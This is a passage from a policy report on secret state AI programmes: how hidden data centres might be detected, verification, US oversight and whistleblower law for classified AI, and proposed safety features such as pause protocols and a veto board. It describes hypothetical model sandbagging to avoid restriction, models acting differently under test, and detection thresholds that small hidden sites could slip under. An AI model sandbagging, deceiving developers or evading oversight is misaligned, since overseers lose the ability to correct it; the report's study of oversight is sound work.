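| 1 year | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 40,000 | 56 MW |
| 2 years | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 13,000 | 19 MW |
| 3 years | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 4,500 | 6 MW |

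By the third year, though, the secret programme would have matched a model that everyone else had long since overtaken. A state that wanted to keep up with the frontier would probably still need a very large site. But some level of capability is enough to cause a disaster, and reaching that level keeps getting cheaper.

### What outsiders can see

Large data centres are fairly easy to spot in satellite images, mainly because of their cooling equipment. A 10 MW site holds about 10,000 H100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Joshua Clymer's estimate that such a site could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and a building that small would not normally have large cooling towers. Clymer also tested software for finding data centres in satellite images, which found every site above 10 MW in the sample but missed four smaller ones. Below 10 MW, the cooling equipment looks much like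 that of other commercial buildings.

The site in the calculation above is 17 times larger than this threshold, but by the third row of improvements it would be too small to find reliably. Deliberate concealment would make the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with the power of 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. They acknowledge that the 10 MW figure comes from a single piece of open research, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

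Electricity records show a large demand that barely changes between day and night. This narrows the search but can't confirm a secret programme, because cryptocurrency mines and some factories have similar demand.

Chip sales can also help reveal a secret programme, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all the advanced processors, and three firms make the special memory they need. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the buildings for only 15% of the chips, but it looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that further tracing would leave on the order of a million chips without a known owner. That is about eight times as many as the imaginary training run needs.

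Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal what it is used for. The Pentagon rents models and computing from companies whose data centres are publicly known, so even a complete count of chips could miss classified work done on them. Such a count would be even less likely to reveal a programme that adapts an existing model, because adapting a model needs far less computing than training one from scratch.

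The other main source of evidence is people who know about the programme. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists common objections to the idea that a company could secretly use AI to speed up its own research. They include the risk of leaks, which grows with the number of people who know, and the likelihood that foreign intelligence agencies would find out anyway.

On these estimates, a secret programme is far more likely to employ a spy than to have an ethical leak. The estimate from the reader of *Snowdenizing UFAI* implies at most one ethical leak a year among five million people with high clearances. At that rate, a programme with 1,000 staff would have less than a 0.1% chance of such a leak in three years. Roughly one person in a thousand at Los Alamos was a spy. At that rate, a programme with 1,000 staff would have a 63% chance of employing at least one, and a programme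 with 50 would have a 5% chance.

These comparisons are crude, because most people with clearances never learn anything as alarming as a dangerous AI programme, and those who did might be much more willing to talk. But the figures suggest that a rival would find out first. They also partly support Kokotajlo's fear that secrecy will become easier once AI does most of the research, because fewer people will have to know.

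### What inspectors and new hardware would add

Some of these methods work without the other side's consent, while others need a treaty or equipment that developers have not yet installed widely. Researchers have proposed the following:

| Method | What it can reveal | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large buildings, construction and cooling equipment | No consent |
| Electricity records | Large, steady demand | Help from power companies |
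| Chip tracking | How many chips a buyer received and where they went | Help from manufacturers, and ideally inspectors in their factories |
| Spies, interviews and whistleblowers | Secret research and the purpose of a site | People willing to talk, and legal protection for whistleblowers |
| Inspectors and cameras | Missing chips, undeclared rooms and tampering | Permission to enter |
| Power, heat and network meters | Whether the chips' activity fits what the developer declared | Permission to install them |
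| Repeating parts of a declared training run | Whether the developer described the run truthfully | Secure access to records of the run |
| Checks built into chips | Where a chip is and what sort of work it does | New or modified hardware or software |

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, human sources could be ready to use in less than a year. Whistleblower programmes and chip tracking could still work if a developer spread its training over several small sites, which satellites might miss, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Inspectors could use the security cameras already in data centres, but they would need to be sure that nobody had altered the footage.

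A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require continuous checks on chips at declared sites. At sites with national security work, foreign inspectors might have less physical access and rely more on automatic measurements. The draft compares this approach to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which increasingly supplements its inspections of nuclear sites with round-the-clock surveillance.

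Koopmanschap and Barten report that this treaty would monitor groups of chips as small as 16 H100s. Satellites reliably find groups of about 10,000, more than 600 times as many. The treaty would therefore have to rely on knowing where almost every chip went after it left the factory. That is feasible for new chips, because few companies make them, but millions of chips were sold before anyone tracked them. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of a treaty.

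Limits on research would be harder to check than limits on training, since a small team can work out a better method without a large data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms that might help, including some aimed at secret projects. It ranks them by an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks, so the ranking is a starting point for testing them but doesn't show that they work.

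### The chance of finding a hidden project

The closest thing to a published estimate comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and check on each other. In their summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. They say verification hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion and might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

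The remaining computing power is the problem. A commenter under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that, if China began a competent effort a year before the agreement, it could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (with 80% confidence) before the United States had unambiguous evidence of cheating. The median estimate was the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, about 12 times what the hypothetical training run needs.

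The 1.5 million figure is an estimate of how much China could hide, not of how likely someone would be to find it. One of the plan's authors told the commenter that it did not yet take account of detection. The team also had different intuitions about secret projects and remains very uncertain. "Unambiguous evidence" is a demanding standard, so American intelligence might have strong suspicions long before it had proof.

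It is hard to confirm that a suspicious site houses a secret project because so many ordinary sites look similar. Suppose there are 1,000 data centres above 10 MW (Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325) and one of them houses a secret AI project. If analysts flag the secret project 90% of the time but also flag 5% of the ordinary sites, they will have about 50 false alarms, and any given flagged site will have a less than 2% chance of being the secret one. An informant or an inspection could raise that figure quickly, but more satellite pictures of the same roof probably could not.

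A major intelligence service searching for a secret programme therefore seems likely to find one that trains a model at the 2026 frontier in its own new building. Its chance of finding secret work inside a known data centre is much lower, and a member of the public looking for either has a lower chance still.

### Finding a site does not make it safe

Long before the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, foreign governments knew where the power station was, but not that its control rods, which operators insert to shut a reactor down, could briefly increase its power. Soviet specialists had seen this happen at another plant three years earlier, but the warning did not reach Chernobyl's operators in a useful form.

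An AI site would be even harder to judge from outside. Satellites can show how much cooling it has, and meters can help show whether its chips are training a model. Neither can show whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test, whether anyone has read the safety team's last report, or whether any team has the power to stop the run.

Whether inspectors allowed inside would do better depends on what they came to check. The IAEA's safeguards inspectors look for missing nuclear material, while separate teams review the safety of power stations at the invitation of governments. Most of the AI methods above resemble safeguards inspections. To judge safety, someone would need to test the model and see the developers' own results, as a verification unit inside the project might. Even someone with that access could miss things, as Segrè missed some of the boxes at Oak Ridge.

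Discovery could make a careless programme more dangerous if its managers then hurried to finish first, or if a rival responded with sabotage, as the theory of mutual assured AI malfunction predicts. But it could also calm a race based on a mistaken belief about a rival, as happened when American satellites found so few Soviet missiles. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that trusted, confidential ways to check claims about AI could reduce the risk of escalation. These checks would work best for claims about size, since a government can prove that it has no more than a given number of chips more easily than it can prove that its model is safe.

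### The US-China incident channel

When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official accounts. The White House used "Super Intelligence", the federal term for AI, while the Chinese government used "AI". The White House promised the next exchange by November, and Beijing said it would take place in November. Neither account specified when the channel would open or which incidents it would cover.

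In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent that broke into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other.

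The reporting system that Emil Michael is building for American companies could supply part of this, but an incident in a classified programme might never enter it. The channel also depends on governments being willing to report, and a government that reported an accident in a secret programme would have to admit that the programme existed. The Soviet Union publicly acknowledged the Chernobyl accident only after workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Foreign victims might similarly notice if an AI system broke into their computers, but they would see no sign of a dangerous failure that stayed inside the secret site.

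On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If they did, the dialogue might do more for safety than the channel, because the people running a secret programme could benefit from a better test without ever admitting they used it.

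Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough and Washington had not yet published its own account. Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the dialogue, so it may count as the promised exchange. But the early reports described no formal session of the dialogue and gave no opening date for the channel.

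Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China objected. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, had said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

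## The oversight that classified AI work has today

Satellites and power meters can't show whether a secret AI project is safe, so any check on its safety has to come from people with access to it. In the United States, a presidential memorandum, a Pentagon directive and several sections of the annual defence acts apply to classified AI. They deal mostly with how the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI, and much less with the training of new, more capable models, where a loss of control might begin.

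### The 2024 rules and their repeal

President Biden set the first detailed rules in October 2024 with NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A companion framework banned some uses, such as tracking people solely for exercising their right to free speech, or removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons. It allowed other "high-impact" uses with precautions. One such use was letting an AI rewrite malicious software without human oversight in a way that risked unintended effects.

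Before putting AI to a high-impact use, an agency had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and train its operators. The agency's chief AI officer could waive these precautions in writing if they seriously obstructed critical operations. Each agency also had to give the president's national security adviser a yearly inventory of its high-impact uses. The public did not see these inventories.

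President Trump replaced all this on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. Many of the banned uses would still break other laws, and agencies may keep their internal rules until they rewrite them.

The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden policies, saw more continuity than change, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. The text partly supports both views. Trump kept the general commitments to testing and human control but dropped the specific bans and the paperwork that would show whether agencies were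 honouring those commitments.

The memorandum called for a new governance policy with reporting requirements by 3 September, and standard testing methods by 3 October. It also called for a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues", so the rules for the most dangerous work may be secret.

The memorandum's definitions suggest that whoever drafted it knew something about alignment. It defines "steerability" as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, and "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. All AI that the agencies adopt is supposed to have both, but the public text contains no instruction to stop if a model lacks them. It also defines "AI incident response" as dealing with degraded performance or lost data, but never uses the term elsewhere. Dealing with a model that performed well while hiding its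 aims would not clearly fit that definition.

Two other provisions matter more for a secret state programme. One lets agencies develop AI internally when a commercial product would not meet their security or mission needs, so a state-built model would not need a new presidential order. The other requires the Department of Energy to use the Genesis Mission to develop AI for national security.

The second requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially modify a system the government depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This is reasonable protection against a supplier switching off a system during an operation. But a company that found a dangerous flaw in a model it had already delivered could no longer shut the model down without official permission.

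Individual agencies can loosen their own limits too. The Department of Homeland Security now lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement of its AI policy, including its list of prohibited uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must document the reasons and can't waive laws or government-wide policy. The policy also covers the department's intelligence units and national security systems.

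### Autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's oldest AI rule is Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version, from 2023, requires the people who command or operate a weapon to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over its use of force. Under this rule, someone might study the situation and decide to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets, without approving every shot.

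According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before troops use it. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need. Since December 2025, the Pentagon has had to tell the defence committees in Congress about each waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified notice that gives the reason.

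This is fairly strong oversight by Pentagon standards, but it covers the wrong things for this report's purposes. The directive applies to weapons and expressly excludes cyber capabilities, so a secret model that could break into computers or automate AI research would need neither review, even though it might be far more dangerous than a drone. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI.

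Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive, and no new version appears to have come out. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense that three months was enough for modest changes but not for a proper overhaul. He said he favoured speed, but that speed without proper testing was "a catastrophe waiting to happen".

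### What Congress has asked for

Congress's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026 is the first to require the Pentagon to plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI). *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gave the department until 1 April 2026 to set up a committee on systems that "approach or achieve" AGI. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. The other members include the deputy heads of the military services, several under secretaries and the chief AI officer, but the section reserves no seat for an outside scientist.

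The committee must write a policy for evaluating and governing such systems, forecast how AI might reach AGI, and study what rivals are doing. It must also assess whether humans could override advanced AI, which comes close to the problem of loss of control. It must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part.

That report could be valuable, but the committee can't approve or stop a project. It has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months, so Basumallik and colleagues expect perhaps three or four meetings before the report is due. By the end of June, they had found no public sign that the committee existed. The Pentagon did not have to announce it, so the lack of any public sign is weak evidence that the committee doesn't exist. Senator Jim Banks had asked Hegseth for a briefing on the committee in March.

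Section 1533 of the same act requires a team under the chief AI officer to develop a standard way to assess the department's AI models by June 2027, and to use it on every "major" system by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Systems still in research or testing don't count.

A secret training run would be exempt on both grounds, because it might have 200 staff and would count as research until somebody put the finished model into service. Basumallik and colleagues point out that these exclusions may cover the Pentagon's most powerful systems, in situations where the stakes are highest and monitoring is hardest. The timetable is also slow for AI, since companies will release many new models before the first assessment is due.

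A draft of the next defence act, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026, would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and would require autonomous weapons to have a way for humans to intervene. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to check that these weapons work against realistic enemies, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

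The repository is the most useful of these ideas for AI safety, because a record of near misses could reveal a pattern that people working on a single project would miss. But the draft's provisions concern autonomous weapons and military AI already in use, and it is unclear whether the repository would include a laboratory's training failures. Congress had not passed the act by 17 November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The Democrats who take over in January have promised intense oversight of Pentagon contracts.

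### Who can see inside a special access programme

The law now requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about its special access programmes, a requirement that did not exist during the Manhattan Project. The department must notify the armed services and appropriations committees 30 days before it starts a programme, and send them a report on its programmes every year.

The defence secretary can waive the normal reporting for a programme if he decides that the reporting would harm national security. He then has to inform only the chair and the senior opposition member of each committee. At most about a dozen of the 535 members of Congress would know about such a programme, and they could not discuss it with their colleagues. An intelligence agency would report its project to the intelligence committees, under separate rules.

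Congress can stop a programme by cutting its funding, but that usually takes months and a vote. Members also need to know what to ask. A briefing might cover a project's cost and schedule accurately but leave out a failed alignment test because nobody thought to ask about alignment tests. Congress funded its own Office of Technology Assessment until 1995. The Government Accountability Office now employs scientists, but they need access to a programme before they can examine it.

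Inspectors general are the other main outside overseers. Each large department has one, who can investigate waste, abuse and danger and reports to both Congress and the head of the department. The Pentagon's inspector general has less freedom than most, because the defence secretary can block an investigation that involves intelligence, sensitive operational plans or other serious national security matters. The inspector general must then tell Congress, so a few legislators will find out.

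An inspector general can recommend stopping a project but can't order it. The job has also become less secure. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate them.

The Pentagon set up a small office in 2022 to oversee its responsible use of AI. By February 2026, the office had filled three of its ten posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). That is a very small staff for a department that wants every new frontier model in use within a month.

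The public sees little of this work. Civilian agencies publish inventories of how they use AI, but national security systems are exempt. Reporters can ask for contracts under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the government withhold anything properly classified. Biddle sued and obtained files that included one contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks. In September he was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies.

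The order that governs classification forbids officials from classifying information to hide a violation of law or prevent embarrassment. People with access can formally challenge a classification they think is wrong. But a report on a dangerous model would usually contain real secrets too, so an official who wanted to hide the report could often give a legitimate reason for classifying it.

### Laws that stop at national security

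The European Union's AI Act, the most extensive AI law in the world, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 2(3) excludes these systems whether a state or a company does the work. If police later used the same system, the Act would apply to that use.

A company must still follow the rules before it can sell its ordinary model in Europe, even if an army uses a secret version. The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply from about 10²⁵ training operations, and the training run imagined in the last section would use 50 times as many. A state project that never put its model on the European market would have none of these duties.

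The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, has similar gaps. It does not cover national defence. Countries also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it.

Some American states now regulate frontier AI developers. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's will follow in January 2027. California's law requires developers to report serious safety incidents, and the largest ones must also publish their safety plans. But the law's definition of a developer covers companies and other nongovernmental groups, and a state generally can't regulate the federal government without permission from Congress.

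The state law still applies to a company doing classified work in California, except where the law strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The company can also remove national security information from what it publishes. It would almost certainly commit a federal crime if it sent a state office details of a special access programme.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 leaves the same gap. Trump signed it with the heads of six technology companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented the accord as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

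The accord is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding", and its commitments are for frontier developers, according to MeriTalk. The president's signature does not appear to commit the Pentagon or any other agency to accept an auditor. The companies' promises might extend to their classified contracts, but an auditor without the right clearance could not examine those contracts.

### Whistleblower protection for people with clearances

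Cleared staff can lawfully report problems, through routes that depend on who employs them. The laws protect them from retaliation for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing to certain people. They do not let anyone give secrets to the press, and courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence for doing so.

The Whistleblower Protection Act covers most civilian employees of the Pentagon. They can take classified concerns to an inspector general, to the Office of Special Counsel (an independent agency that protects federal workers) or, under some conditions, to Congress. Members of the armed forces have a separate right to contact an inspector general or a member of Congress.

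A similar law protects employees of Pentagon contractors who report to an inspector general, a member of Congress, the Government Accountability Office, the official who oversees the contract or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct. The report must be about something like a violation of law, gross mismanagement or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, says a government AGI project should loosen that last criterion.

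The phrase "substantial and specific" danger fits a leaking fuel tank better than an AI model that behaves suspiciously. When courts apply it, they consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. An AI researcher might answer that the model could kill everyone, that it probably won't, and that nobody knows when it might happen. The severity would count in her favour, but the low probability and unknown timing could make her concern sound like speculation.

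Staff and contractors of the intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to their inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. A difference of opinion about public policy does not count as an urgent concern, so managers could try to describe a warning about alignment as a disagreement over how much risk to accept.

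Something like this happened in 2019, over a complaint about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress after government lawyers concluded that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. He handed it over only after a public row, which was possible because the inspector general had told the committees that a complaint existed.

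It is illegal for an agency to retaliate against staff who use any of these routes, but it can ruin a career by taking away a security clearance. Staff who think they lost a clearance as punishment can appeal to an inspector general. Courts are very reluctant to intervene, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that they should generally leave clearance decisions to the executive.

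Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect people who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court. If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

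The bill seems to cover an AI company's employees and contractors even when the company works for the government. But it is aimed at private employers and does not clearly cover people who work directly for a federal agency. It would also keep the phrase about substantial and specific danger. A worker with classified evidence would still have to find someone cleared to hear it.

### An engineer sees signs of deception

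Suppose that an engineer works for an AI company on a classified training run in a Pentagon special access programme. She reads what the model wrote to itself while it took a routine test of its hacking skill. In 3 of 200 attempts, it planned to do badly on purpose so that its developers would not restrict it. These are the people she might think of telling:

| Person | May she tell them? | Must they understand AI? | Can they stop the run? |
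|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager or a colleague on the same task | Yes | No, though they probably do | The manager may be able to pause it |
| The Pentagon official in charge of the programme | Yes | No | Yes |
| Her company's chief executive or main safety team | Only if they have access to the programme | No | They can ask the Pentagon to |
| The Pentagon's inspector general | Yes, through a secure channel | No | No |
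| The Government Accountability Office | Yes, if its staff have access | No | No |
| A member of a defence committee | Yes, if the member has access | No | Only by persuading Congress or the Pentagon |
| A government AI tester outside the programme | No, unless the programme grants access | Probably, to do the job | No |
| An outside scientist or a journalist | No | No | No |

Someone with evidence of a problem in a secret AI programme has no clear right to tell anyone whose job requires an understanding of AI. The law calls for inspectors general with proven ability in fields such as accounting, law or investigation. Emil Michael's post, under secretary for research and engineering, requires a background in technology, science or engineering, but not in AI, and she might have no way to reach him. The British and American testing institutes have people who could judge her evidence, but she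 would need the programme's permission to show it to them.

This matters because an investigator could easily miss her evidence. If the model plans to cheat in 1.5% of attempts, an investigator who repeats the test 20 times has about a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.985²⁰), and might conclude in good faith that she was mistaken. An expert would run the test thousands of times and look for the same behaviour elsewhere. An inspector general can bring in an expert, but the law doesn't require it, and the programme would have to give the expert access.

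Her manager is the person most likely to understand the problem, but his career may depend on finishing the run. If he dismisses it, she can go to the Pentagon official in charge, who has the same deadline. The inspector general is more independent but can't halt the training while he investigates. If she worked for an intelligence agency, officials would have 21 days to get an urgent concern to Congress, about a sixth of a 120-day run.

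If a model deceives its developer to get around controls during an unclassified run at a Californian company, state law may require the company to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The duty applies if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. No public federal rule requires anyone to report the same behaviour in a classified run.

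## Proposals for a safer state programme

An engineer who finds signs of deception in a classified model may have nobody suitable to tell. A fair test of any reform is whether her warning would reach someone who understands it and has the power to stop the work, and whether the arrangement would still function under a leader who wanted speed.

The most detailed reforms come from Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who in 2025 proposed seven safety features for a centralised project, a single national effort to build AGI under direct government control. She based them partly on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, which gave her ideas and precedents but did not test whether the features work. She takes no position on whether such a project is likely or desirable. If one exists, she wants it to keep measuring how hard alignment is and to remain able to stop racing to build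 AGI if the evidence is unfavourable.

### Getting a warning to the top

Her first feature is information escalation. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders, auditors and risk monitors regularly, perhaps every quarter. They would also report whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list or "effective compute" had grown by a set factor. Effective compute measures the scale of training, counting better methods as well as more chips. OpenAI's rules at the time called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase.

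Hastings-Woodhouse proposes reporting discoveries that can't wait for the next report through a system modelled on CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies use to send urgent warnings to the president. Slow warnings under President Eisenhower showed the need for such a system. According to NSA's *Did Anyone Tell the President?*, he learned of the Soviet satellite Sputnik 24 hours after its launch in 1957. During the Suez crisis a year earlier, an alert by the NSA's director took seven hours to leave the building.

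*Notes on the Critic System*, a declassified CIA article by Tidwell, describes how the US sped up urgent intelligence reports. During a crisis between Turkey and Syria in 1957, these reports took an average of nine and a half hours to get from the field to intelligence users in Washington. From July 1958, field staff marked any message in certain categories with the word CRITIC, and it went to all the main intelligence agencies at once. The average fell to about an hour and a half in the first few months, and to an hour or less by the end of the first year. To get closer to the goal of ten minutes, the NSA installed a device that recognised the code letters and kept the line to Washington clear until the message had gone through.

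Hastings-Woodhouse treats these as delivery times to the White House, but Tidwell's averages cover only delivery to the intelligence staff, who still had to evaluate each message before passing it on. That evaluation is the more useful part of the precedent, because a field reporter didn't have to be sure that a message mattered. Someone in Washington could compare it with the others. Some headquarters staff expected every CRITIC message to be momentous, when many were important only as part of a pattern. An AI programme with many compartments has the same problem, as in the earlier example of the odd test result and the unexplained network traffic. But an AI version of CRITIC would need specialists at the receiving end, because otherwise the president might get a warning within the hour and have nobody to explain it.

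People can also misuse a fast channel. One reporter addressed a CRITIC message to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Staff woke him in the middle of the night, and nobody else could receive the message until he released it.

For slower disagreements, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a dissent channel like the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors. Three people, ideally experts from outside the dissenter's chain of command, review the complaint and try to settle it, and the dissenter can appeal. A representative can speak for a dissenter who wants to stay anonymous. Anonymity would be hard to keep in a compartment where only four people had read the relevant log, so she also wants stronger legal protection. Staff might need only a reasonable belief that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely, rather than evidence of a "substantial and specific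 danger".

### Who could stop a training run

Her pause protocols would let any member of the technical staff, however junior, halt a training run by calling a designated senior colleague, whose job would be to stop it. Senior staff would take turns at this duty and stay away from the model while on call, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk them out of stopping it. Within an hour, whoever requested the pause would explain it to the compliance and risk teams. If the teams found the threat credible, it would go to the project's board and a senior official within several more hours. Only the board could decide whether to resume the run or end it permanently.

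Toyota has a similar rule. Anyone on its production lines can pull a cord that stops the line if they suspect a fault.

Staff might stop a run needlessly, out of nervousness or to sabotage it. If 200 people worked on a 120-day run and one in ten of them each stopped it needlessly for an hour, the run would lose 20 hours, or less than 1% of its length. A saboteur could stop the run repeatedly, but everyone would know who was doing it. Hastings-Woodhouse also considers a weaker rule, under which staff could only request a pause and the risk team would have to answer quickly. She thinks the choice depends on how fast a loss of control could happen, which nobody knows.

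The president could also order a halt, for example during a crisis with China. The data centre would have no connection to outside networks, so he would have to call the same designated person.

The project would make planned stops at four points: before the main training run, after it, before staff start using the model internally, and whenever they want to give it access to more systems or data. At each point the developers would have to present a safety case and get it approved by a supermajority of the board. American nuclear regulators already ask for something similar. A reactor's designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. But Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody yet knows how to write a complete safety case for AI models much more advanced than today's, and she concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

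### A board that can refuse

The board is the most important of the seven features because its members would understand the risks and have the power to stop unsafe work. It would consist of civilian technical experts, and an act of Congress would make its decisions binding. The board would decide whether a larger training run or a new internal use was safe enough, but not what the government should do with the finished model. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that these questions are hard to separate, since members who fear a rival may accept more risk without noticing.

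Choosing the members would be hard because a strong publication record is not enough. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom hadn't heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. She suggests looking at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and at independent groups such as METR.

The supermajority rule makes a dangerous run less likely to continue. If five members each have an independent 40% chance of wrongly voting to continue such a run, it continues 32% of the time when three votes are enough and 9% of the time when four are needed. If a president has filled three of the seats with people who always vote to continue, the three-vote rule never stops the run, but the four-vote rule still stops it 36% of the time.

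Two other groups would give the board information. An audit team would check whether the project followed its own rules and whether those rules were adequate. The project might have its own special inspector general, as the reconstruction of Afghanistan did, with staff who know AI. A separate risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, though the estimate would only be a rough guess. In 1983 the National Research Council advised federal agencies to distinguish between measuring a risk and deciding what to do about it. It advised against giving the two jobs to entirely separate staff, who might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers separate staff because the pressure to produce a convenient estimate would be so strong.

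### Rivals and automated research

A leader who wants to move faster will usually say that a rival is close behind, and two of the features would let others check that claim. A geopolitics division would track foreign AI projects. It would be independent of the people building the American project, who could use an alarming estimate to justify going faster. The division would also prepare for an American pause, a threat of war, a Chinese AGI, the theft of the model weights, and an attempt by insiders to seize power. If the project paused because of a danger the board found credible, the government would tell China, show it evidence if possible, and propose a treaty.

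The verification project would develop ways to check compliance with such a treaty, including chips that block forbidden work. One group of designers thought 18 months of concentrated effort could produce convincing prototypes. A national laboratory such as Sandia could run the project outside the secret core, with less strict security clearances and foreign partners. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for cooperation between rivals in 1988, when they jointly tested methods for measuring each other's underground nuclear explosions.

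The last feature is a plan for automated research that limits how much authority AI systems could have and how far they could speed up the work. Hastings-Woodhouse reasons that if AI made development 30 times faster, people might have to do 30 times as much reviewing per month. A review team of ten would then have to grow to 300, which would make it harder to keep the programme secret. Without a limit on speed, reviewers would approve work they hadn't had time to read.

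### Scientists who advised in secret

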